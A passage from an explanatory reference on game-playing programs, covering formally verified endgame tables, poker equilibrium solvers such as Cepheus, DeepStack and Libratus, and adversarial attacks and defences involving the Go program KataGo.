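A stricter approach is to prove that every entry in a table follows from the rules of the game. Hurd did this for small chess endings in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (2005), using HOL4, a proof assistant. Proof assistants are software that accepts a proof only if a small trusted core has checked every step.

Hurd began with a general definition of a two-player game, which consists of the legal positions, the moves each player can make and the positions that count as won. For chess, with White as the player trying to win, it leads to these sets:

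- B(0) contains the positions in which Black is to move and is already checkmated.
- W(n) contains the positions in which White is to move and has at least one move into B(n).
- B(n + 1) contains everything in B(n), together with the positions in which Black has at least one legal move and every such move leads into W(n).

B(n) therefore contains exactly the positions in which White can force checkmate within n moves, whatever Black does. The condition that Black must have a legal move excludes stalemate, which is a draw.

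Hurd then wrote out the laws of chess in about 60 definitions. The official handbook says that a rook may move to any square along the file (column) or rank (row) it stands on. In Hurd's version, the rook's starting and ending squares must share a file or a rank and must not be the same square. Another definition stops pieces from jumping over others. Hurd also had to state that every piece stands on the board, since otherwise the definitions would describe chess on an infinite board. He kept the definitions close to ordinary descriptions of the game so that a reader could compare the two.

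These definitions determine which positions belong in each set, but a single four-piece ending can have tens of millions of winning positions, too many to list in a proof. Hurd instead encoded each position as a string of 0s and 1s giving the squares of its pieces. He represented each set by a binary decision diagram, a compact chart that shows whether the position encoded by a given string is in the set. For each n, HOL4 then proved that the diagrams for W(n) and B(n) accept exactly the positions in their respective sets. A user can ask about one position and receive a theorem, for example that White can force checkmate within 15 moves but not within 14.

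The result still depends on the definitions, HOL4's core and the separate program that calculates with the charts. Hurd marked every theorem as relying on that program. We no longer have to take on trust the reasoning that connects the rules to the table, which is where errors such as the missing checkmates arise.

This proof method has covered only a small part of chess. Hurd's tables cover all four-piece endings without pawns or castling, counting the kings as pieces. Ordinary chess tables, which lack such proofs, now extend to seven pieces. The checkers databases hold 39 trillion positions.

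*Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq*, a blog post from October 2023, describes how its author used another proof assistant to prove the table-generating program correct, instead of proving each table correct. The proof covers any game that has finitely many positions and meets a few other conditions. It shows that the program records a win in n moves exactly when a player can force a win in n moves and no fewer, and that it leaves out exactly the drawn positions. The proof assumes that the storage structure behaves as described, and running the program also involves an automatic translation into another programming language. The author used the program to solve a simple game in which three hunters try to trap a bear. He judged that the current version would probably not be feasible for chess with more than four pieces.

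### The cost of checking and the cost of finding

A mathematical proof may take years to find but only an afternoon to check, because the reader can skip the attempts that failed. For the same reason, a proof assistant can check a long proof by an AI system without repeating the search that produced it.

Timothy Chow argued in August 2014 that checking a result usually takes exponentially less effort than discovering it, but that the two may take comparable effort for results such as "checkers is a draw", because a much shorter certificate may not exist. He made the argument on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, in an exchange with the computer scientist Josef Urban (2014) titled *Formally verifying "checkers is a draw"*. Even the smallest proof that a player can draw must answer every move by the opponent. If the opponent has eight choices at each of 20 turns, the answers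 cover 8<sup>20</sup> lines of play, or about 10<sup>18</sup>, without accounting for positions that several lines share.

Complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, also suggests that some winning positions on large checkers boards have no short, quickly checkable certificate. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have such certificates. In 1984 J. M. Robson proved that checkers on an n × n board is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, which means that it is as hard as any problem in that class. If every winning position on every board had a short, quickly checkable certificate, NP and EXPTIME would be the same class, which few complexity theorists believe.

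That result concerns ever larger boards, so it can't rule out a short proof for the ordinary 8 × 8 game. Chow thought that checkers' complexity class was probably not directly relevant. Some games do have short proofs. In the counter game from the start of this reference, a player who can leave a multiple of three counters can win from a pile of any size, and the proof takes a few lines. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for checkers.

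The team's own figures fit Chow's suspicion. The finished proof kept 3.3 million of the 15 million positions sent to the solvers, so knowing from the start which ones mattered would have saved less than four-fifths of this part of the work. The saving might be larger inside each solver's search, where many tries also turned out to be unnecessary, but no count of those is available.

Takizawa measured how many positions different kinds of solution involve for smaller games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, trying to line up four. The Othello figures are for a 6 × 6 board.

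| Positions | Connect Four | 6 × 6 Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a weak solution | 96 million | 1.3 billion |
| Stored for a semi-strong solution | 342 million | 97 million |
| Further positions needed to check the semi-strong solution | 157 million | 42.9 billion |
| Reachable under the rules | 4.5 trillion | at least 4.5 trillion (count unfinished) |

The Connect Four program had to visit 96 million positions to establish the game value, even though it could look up the best moves in an existing solution. That is about one in 47,000 of the positions the rules allow, but far too many for a person to read. Choosing differently among equally good moves might give a smaller proof.

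The work needed to check a solution also varies greatly between games. In Connect Four, checking takes fewer extra positions than a program needs to play. In 6 × 6 Othello, it takes about 440 times as many as a program needs to play. The games differ in their scoring and in how the program chose moves, so the figures don't show which difference was responsible. Takizawa's public files for the Othello result take up 138 gigabytes. For Go under the rule against repeated positions, Kharma and Schintke could not produce a certificate for outsiders to check. It would have to record how each result depends on earlier moves, and nobody has yet worked out how to do that.

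Chow also expected that if a library of verified mathematics contained results that take months to check, people would store them as proved and stop checking them, so a later copying mistake could go unnoticed. Urban replied that no computer check gives complete certainty, but that a random physical fault is already very unlikely to make a false proof pass once, and far less likely to do so twice. He added that users often recheck the large public libraries from scratch, sometimes with a single command. A proof the size of the one for checkers is much less likely to be rechecked that way.

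## What can be guaranteed in poker?

A perfect checkers program never loses a game. No such guarantee is possible in poker, because a player with good cards can beat one who plays better. The strongest possible guarantee is an average result over many hands. Cepheus, a program from 2015, comes very close to the best possible guarantee of this kind for one two-player form of poker. Programs now beat professionals in larger forms, but their guarantees are much weaker or missing.

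### Why looking ahead is not enough

In checkers both players see the whole board, so a program can work out a position's value from the moves that follow. A poker player doesn't know which position the game has reached, because the opponent's cards are hidden. The value of a bet also depends on what the opponent concludes from it, which depends on how often the player bets with other hands.

Suppose the pot holds two chips and only one bet remains. Ann's hand is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and only she knows which. She can bet two chips, and Bob must then match the bet or fold, giving up the pot.

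- If Ann bets only with winning hands, Bob can fold every time. She collects the two-chip pot half the time, an average of one chip.
- If she always bets, Bob can always match her. She gains four chips with a winning hand and loses two with a losing one, which again averages one.
- If she bets with every winning hand and a random half of the losing ones, she averages one and a half chips whatever Bob does.

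The bluffs have to be random. If Bob could predict them, he would match only those bets and fold to the rest.

Ordinary search doesn't find such mixtures. Brown and Sandholm (2019) show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret and the second then responds. A program that looks one move ahead and assumes the second player will choose at random gives all three options a value of zero, so always playing rock looks as good as anything else. But an opponent who notices can switch to paper and win every round. The value at the end of the search isn't fixed, because it depends on the strategy the program is trying to choose.

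The solution is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, picking each option a third of the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees an average score of at least the game value against any opponent, even one who knows the strategy.

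Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is the gap between the game value and the strategy's average score against the opponent best able to beat it. In rock-paper-scissors with one point at stake, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and choosing each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

### Learning from regret

A program can approach an equilibrium by playing against itself and tracking its regret for each action, which is how much more it would have scored by choosing that action. In the next round, it follows a rule called regret matching and chooses among the actions with positive total regret, in proportion to those totals.

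Suppose a program starts rock-paper-scissors by choosing each option a third of the time, and its opponent plays paper. Rock would have scored −1, paper 0 and scissors +1, while the program's mixture scored 0 on average. Only scissors would have beaten that average, so only scissors has a positive regret, and the program plays it in round two. The opponent then plays rock, and the program scores −1. Rock would have scored 0 and paper +1, so the regrets for this round are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors.

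| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from round one | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Regret from round two | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total under regret matching | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategy for round three | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Total under the CFR+ rule | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategy for round three | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The last two rows follow the rule used for Cepheus, which resets any negative total to zero after each round. Rock therefore starts round two at 0 instead of −1 and is back in use by round three. Under plain regret matching, an action that did badly for a long time must make up its whole deficit before it is used again, even if it has become the best choice.

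Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, proved that both rules have the same limit on regret. After T rounds with |A| possible actions, the average regret per round is at most

L√(|A|/T),

where L is the largest possible difference between the values of two actions in the same round. In rock-paper-scissors L is 2 and |A| is 3, so after 10,000 rounds the average regret is at most about 0.035, whatever the opponent has done. If two programs play each other and each has an average regret of at most ε, then neither could gain more than 2ε by departing from the pair's average strategies. It is the average that approaches equilibrium. The strategy for a single round may keep swinging, as it did when the program switched entirely to scissors.

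Poker has too many possible plans to treat each one as an action. Even Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 decision points, has more than 10<sup>86</sup> plans. A decision point groups all the positions that a player cannot tell apart, such as those that differ only in the opponent's cards. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which dates from 2007, keeps a separate set of regrets at each decision point. It calculates them as if the player had been trying to reach that point, and weights them by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would allow it. The regret for any complete plan is at most the sum of the regrets at all the decision points, so it is enough to reduce the regret at each point separately.

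CFR+ combines this method with the reset rule. It also updates the two players' strategies in turn and goes through the whole game each time, whereas most earlier versions sampled parts of it.

### What Cepheus achieved

Cepheus plays heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. "Heads-up" means two players, and "limit" means that bet sizes and the number of raises are fixed. Each player receives two private cards, and up to five shared cards follow over four rounds of betting. Before the deal, one player puts a fixed amount called the big blind into the pot, and the dealer puts in half as much. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per game, or mbb, where a game is a single hand.

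The game has 3.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> possible states, fewer than checkers, and 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. Treating equivalent suits as the same leaves 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup> decision points, about a thousand times more than in any hidden-information game solved before. Compression reduced the space needed to store the strategy and regrets from 262 terabytes to 10.9. The computation went through the game 1,579 times and took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, or 900 core-years.

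In January 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that the game was "essentially weakly solved". They also proved that the dealer has an advantage worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per game. The players take turns as dealer, so this advantage evens out. The final strategy of their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb, which means that it loses less than a thousandth of a big blind per game on average, even to a perfect opponent. Allis's strong solution has no clear meaning here, because the value of a later position depends on how the players got there.

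The theorem about CFR+ covers a weighted average of the strategies from every pass. Cepheus uses the final strategy instead, because it turned out to be less exploitable. Tammelin and colleagues observed that final strategies approach equilibrium in practice, but did not prove that they must. The lack of a proof doesn't weaken the guarantee for Cepheus, because Bowling's team calculated the finished strategy's exploitability by working out the best possible replies to it. The team tested this calculation on small games and against independent results for simple strategies.

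The word "essentially" also has an exact meaning. Imagine someone who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without missing a day. That comes to about 61 million games. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck shifts the average over a lifetime by a standard deviation of 5/√61,320,000. In a normal distribution, one result in 20 falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below the expected value. The threshold is therefore

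1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds,

or about 1 mbb. A perfect opponent could expect to win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus in that lifetime, but would still have at least a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. The threshold is a reasonable convention, but it is not a natural boundary. Ten such players who pooled their results could detect an exploitability of about a third of a thousandth, and so could show that Cepheus is not perfect.

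The guarantee applies only to the long run. Over 100 games, luck alone produces a standard deviation of 50 big blinds, so Cepheus can easily lose an evening's play to a beginner. The strategy is also not designed to win as much as possible from weak players, though it still does well against them. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in an extended version of the paper, report that Cepheus won an average of 170 mbb per game over 3.6 million games against visitors to its website. Among visitors who had played at least 500 games, it beat the strongest fifth by 87 mbb per game, compared with the 50 that professionals regard as a good margin.

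The same paper compares the exploitability of older programs with how much they lost to Cepheus.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Polaris had narrowly beaten professionals in 2008. Hyperborean, from the following year, did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was nearly twice as exploitable. Its developers had solved a simplified game in separate fragments, which allowed more detail but didn't guarantee that the fragments fitted together. Matches against Cepheus barely revealed this problem because Cepheus doesn't look for weaknesses in its opponents.

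### Strong programs with large weaknesses

In no-limit hold'em a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. The two-player version has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, so no program can go through them all even once. For years the best programs solved a smaller game, called an abstraction, which grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they treated each real situation as the closest one in the smaller game.

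Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to test these programs without solving the full game. Their tester has access to a program's strategy but not to its cards. From each of the program's actions, it works out how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. It then makes whichever bet would win the most if nobody bet again afterwards. Since the tester plays by the rules, its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability, and the strongest possible opponent may win more.

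A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb when paying the big blind and 500 when paying the small one, an average of 750. Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition, including those that placed second and third in 2016. All four had an exploitability above 3,180 mbb, more than four times the average loss from always folding.

The competition results had not revealed this. Fewer than 24 mbb separated the top three programs in their matches with one another. The second-placed program, Slumbot, beat the third, Act1, but Act1 was less exploitable. Grouping hands together caused most of the weakness, but removing the groups was not enough to fix it. A fifth program treated every hand separately and allowed only one bet size besides going all in. An opponent restricted to the same bets could win at most 90 mbb from it, but the tester won 2,403 mbb by using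 other sizes.

If the tester finds no weakness in a program, that is little evidence that the program has none. When the tester was restricted to the fifth program's own bets, it lost to that program by 536 mbb, even though a better opponent could have beaten the program by 90 mbb.

### Solving part of a game safely

A program could avoid these simplifications by working out a more exact strategy for each situation as it arises. In checkers, it can analyse the current position and ignore the rest of the game. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to show why this fails when information is hidden.

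In a simple two-player game, only the first player sees how a coin lands. She can sell the coin, which earns her 50 cents if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. If she doesn't sell, the second player guesses which side it shows. A correct guess costs her a dollar, and a wrong one earns her a dollar. The second player's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time, which holds her to an average of zero. If the payoffs for selling heads and tails are swapped, he should guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same. He therefore needs to know what she could have earned by selling to work out how to guess.

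Many programs started from a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and assumed that the opponent had followed it so far. Suppose the blueprint has the first player keep three-quarters of her heads and half of her tails. A coin she keeps is then 60% likely to be heads, so the second player would always guess heads. If the first player realises this, she can sell every heads and keep every tails, averaging 75 cents.

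Safe subgame solving avoids that assumption by giving the opponent an extra option while it calculates the new strategy. With any possible hidden hand, the opponent can leave the subgame and take what that hand could have earned against the blueprint. The new strategy must therefore do at least as well as the blueprint against every hand, which guarantees that exploitability doesn't rise.

Brown and Sandholm directly test the two methods in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, using three simplified forms of poker small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. The figures are in mbb.

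| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving gave the best result in one game and made the strategy almost ten times worse in another. The safe method in the table has a slightly looser guarantee than the one just described, because it uses estimates of what the opponent could have earned. If those estimates are wrong by at most Δ, the strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that solving these parts of the game could achieve. In the large two-round game, the method with the looser guarantee had lower measured exploitability than the methods with the strict guarantee, which got no lower than 18.8.

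Two programs used these ideas to beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. The first was DeepStack, which Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe as working out a new strategy every time it has to act. It remembers only how likely it is to hold each hand, given its play so far, and a limit on what the opponent could have earned with each of theirs. On the first two betting rounds it looks no further than the end of the round, and neural networks estimate the values beyond. A theorem bounds its exploitability by

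k<sub>1</sub>ε + k<sub>2</sub>/√T,

where ε is a limit on the networks' error, T is the number of rounds of regret minimisation, and k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> are constants for the game. This means that better estimates and more computation bring the strategy as close to equilibrium as one likes.

This theorem does not cover the program that played the matches. To act within five seconds, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates the bound. The theorem also requires a limit on the error of every estimate the search uses, but the team reported the networks' average error on test situations. DeepStack beat 33 professionals by an average of 492 mbb over 44,852 games. Lisý and Bowling's tester lost at least 350 mbb to it in every setting. This is encouraging, but the tester had also lost to the fifth program, which had serious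 weaknesses.

Brown and Sandholm's Libratus used a blueprint for most of the first two betting rounds and safe solving for the rest. Whenever an opponent made an unexpected bet in the later rounds, Libratus calculated a reply to that exact amount. In a small test game, exploitability was 119 mbb with this method and 1,465 mbb when the program rounded the bet to a size it had already planned for. The benefit of computing during play later encouraged researchers to give language models more test-time compute.

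In January 2017 Libratus beat four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em by an average of 147 mbb per game over 120,000 games. The 2Δ bound applies to the parts it solved during play and doesn't correct errors in the blueprint. To fill some of the blueprint's gaps, Libratus calculated replies each night to some of the first-round bet sizes that its opponents had used most and the blueprint handled least well. Nobody has calculated Libratus's exploitability in the full game, because the game is too large.

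### More players and shared interests

A guarantee against any opponent is possible only with two players, where one's gain is exactly the other's loss. If one player departs from equilibrium, that player can't do better, so the other can't do worse. This reasoning doesn't hold with more than two players. Researchers have also applied the two-player reasoning to scheduling security patrols.

A player in a three-player game can follow an equilibrium strategy and still lose on average. In one such game, each person shows heads or tails at the same moment, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a chip. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose by tossing a fair coin, because each player then averages zero and nobody can do better by changing alone. But if two players always show heads, the third, who is still tossing a coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses an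 average of one chip per round, while the others gain half a chip each.

Even players who all want to play an equilibrium may choose different ones. In the Lemonade Stand Game, an example from Brown and Sandholm's 2019 paper, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player independently works out an equilibrium and takes a place in it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced. This problem can't occur with two players whose interests are opposed, because any combination of their equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium.

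No efficient method is known for finding equilibria in general games with three or more players, and it isn't clear that playing one would be wise. So Brown and Sandholm designed Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit hold'em, only to beat strong human players consistently. Pluribus combined a blueprint strategy from self-play with search during the game. Computing the blueprint would have cost about $144 on rented computers. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus beat a group of 13 professionals, five at a time, over 10,000 hands. In another experiment, two leading professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, and both lost overall. Brown and Sandholm say their methods have no known strong guarantees in games like this. No theorem would limit Pluribus's losses if several opponents coordinated against it.

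When players partly share interests, they also have to understand one another. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but a driver who follows one of these equilibria may crash if the other driver follows the other. Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, has the same problem because players negotiate alliances in private and then move at the same time. A program that learns only by playing itself may develop habits that human allies don't share. Meta's Cicero, introduced in 2022, therefore combined a language model for negotiation with planning that stayed close to how people play. Over 40 online games, it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. This ranking measures how well Cicero did against those particular players, and it doesn't limit how much Cicero could lose if an ally betrayed it.

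### Larger games since 2025

A player in Texas hold'em can hold only 1,326 pairs of cards, so DeepStack could keep a number for each. Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that uses a neural network to generate likely arrangements of the opponent's pieces. Ataraxos tries out moves against these samples using a second network, then makes one small adjustment to its strategy for the current move. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

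Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing one and drawing four. The games were spread over three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. The result is therefore stronger evidence than a single sitting would be, but it does not measure exploitability, because the opponent best able to exploit the program may find something that a champion missed in 20 games. Programs built in the same way also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game where even an equilibrium would not guarantee a good result with an unfamiliar partner.

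In dark chess, players see only part of the board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, the first program to play it better than any human. The evidence is again its record against the best earlier program and against human players, including the world's strongest.

Lisý and Schmid, who had both worked on DeepStack, used much simpler training for the strategy game Generals.io. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a neural network trained by playing against itself for seven days on four graphics processors, with only wins and losses as feedback. The network came first in all ten weekly rankings of a public league and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The scores show it was the better player,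 but it still lost about a quarter of its games to one of them and over a third to the other.

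## Does beating every human make a game program reliable?

Even a program that has beaten many champions may lose to an opponent trained only to exploit its weaknesses. Researchers trained such an opponent for Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory. This opponent won 97% of its games against a program far stronger than any human, although amateurs can beat the opponent.

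### How AlphaZero chooses a move

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes how much its search differed from traditional methods. Game programmers had learned to try every move, because a harmless-looking one may set up an attack many moves later. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples some lines of play and deliberately skips others, and it worked much better in Go.

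AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks. Its successor AlphaZero, from 2018, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. For any position, AlphaZero's network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search begins at the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest score, where the score is

Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n).

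Q is the average value of the lines tried so far through that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is its number of visits (how many times the search has tried it), N is the total visits for all moves in the position, and C is a constant. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program updates the averages along the path. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move with the most visits. During training, the network learns to predict both the search's choices and the results of the games, which improves the next round of searches.

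The formula also determines which moves the search leaves out. Suppose C is 1, values run from −1 to 1, the move the network rates most probable keeps an average value of 0.6, and untried moves start with a Q of 0. A move with a probability of 10% gets its first visit after about 50 visits to the position. A move with a probability of 1% gets its first visit after about 3,800, and one with a probability of 0.1% after about 360,000. If the network gives the opponent's winning reply a probability of 0.1%, a search of a few thousand visits will never examine it.

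Alpha-beta search skips most lines, but only when logic shows that they can't change the result. Monte Carlo tree search skips lines that the network scores poorly. It also averages the values it finds, so one refutation among hundreds of good-looking lines has little effect until the search returns to it many times. The result is an estimate however long the search runs, unless the program has a separate way to prove wins and losses.

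### An attacker that loses to amateurs

David Wu's KataGo is a publicly available Go program trained much like AlphaZero. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues announced that they had trained a program to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Their program made only legal moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

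AlphaZero trains against itself, whereas this attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random network weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so the team started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

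The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation KataGo had used. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the attacker lost all its next 1,000 games.

A new attacker trained against the corrected program used a very different strategy. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker places a small group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a large ring, and then the attacker surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as a human would, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the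 ring.

This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used for KataGo. A perfect player who took each colour equally often would score at least 50% against anyone, so KataGo is highly exploitable in the sense used for poker. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the attacker, so the results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

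More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it had ten million. With so few games, the true win rate at ten million visits could reasonably be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Searching that much takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several leading Go programs, including some developed separately from KataGo.

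### Three defences and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but the improvement didn't carry over to new attackers. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The table gives the share of games the attacker won at different amounts of search by the defending program. A dash means the study's main results give no figure for that setting.

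| Defence | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | ring attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | ring attack | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | last attacker of the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
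| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained attacker | 81% | 4% | – | under 5% |
| Different kind of network | ring attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently playing as if it could then take one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and the attacker revives a group that had seemed lost. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input includes information about which moves this rule forbids.

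For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in the series. They then trained another attacker from outside the series. It also found a ring attack, with a longer ring and many stones left open to immediate capture, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Humans find these variations about equally easy to answer, but KataGo had to learn them separately.

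The third defence tested whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. The network was convolutional, so it processed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top humans with enough search but lost 78% of its games to an adapted ring attacker. The 467% in the table is high because the program had little training and the attacker's total includes computation inherited from earlier attackers. Adapting the attacker alone took less computation than training the program.

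This result makes it unlikely that the convolutional design alone is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that shares a program's misjudgements would steer the game towards them only by chance. They have not tested this directly.

More search fixed some weaknesses much better than others. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much, and the gift attack also weakened. The gift mistake is only a few moves deep, so KataGo can search past it to positions that its network judges correctly. Ring attacks weaken less, probably because KataGo misjudges the ring for so long that it makes the same error in most of the positions it looks ahead to.

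It is still unknown whether training could eventually remove these weaknesses. Defending against one known attack takes little computation, and Wang and colleagues found that attacking the retrained KataGo took more computation for each gain in win rate. With much more training of this kind, attacks might require too much computation to be practical. But in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so collecting enough examples would take a lot of computation. Both teams also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that aim for an equilibrium, as poker programs do.

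### Where the attacks stand in 2026

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a partial improvement from a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games of the original ring attack, the paper's measure of the attack's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. Ju, Wu and colleagues did not train a new attacker against this network, which is the test earlier defences failed.

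KataGo's developers released transformer networks in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, a note from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that they give significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against newly trained attackers. The result for the earlier transformer gives reason to doubt that the change of design is enough to resist such attackers, but that program was much weaker and had far less training.

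KataGo's ratings can't show whether it is reliable. They come from nearly two million games, but according to KataGo's training site, its networks play only one another in those games. If every network misjudges the same positions, the games will seldom expose the mistake. In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu discusses circular groups as one of the problems that Go programs still find difficult.

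### Strong play and perfect play

Full-board Go is unsolved, so nobody can count all of KataGo's mistakes. Smaller games allow an exact comparison. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, July 2026) trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of exact solvers.

Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns choosing a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The first player can always win on a board with more than one square. If removing only the bottom-right square is a losing move, the opponent has a winning reply. The first player could have opened with that reply and left the same position, because every move also removes the bottom-right square. Like the argument for Hex, this proves that the first player can win but doesn't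 identify the winning moves.

The first player also has a simple winning strategy on a square board. They take the square diagonally next to the losing one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then answer each move in one with the same move in the other. The AlphaZero-style program did this in the sample games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards. It failed on boards with unequal sides, which lack this symmetry.

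Kong and colleagues trained each program three times and recorded 60 complete games in which it played both sides. They also tested positions reached by random moves. As a remedy, they trained a second version with an extra penalty for giving too little probability to the solver's best moves. In each pair of figures below, the first is for ordinary training and the second for training with the solver's help.

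| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9 × 10 | Chomp, 10 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves in complete games | 78.5% / 84.9% | 60.9% / 94.8% | 47.4% / 100% |
| Games without a mistake, out of 60 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 34 | 0 / 60 |
| Best moves in random positions | 58.9% / 76.8% | 50.0% / 100% | 40.0% / 82.9% |

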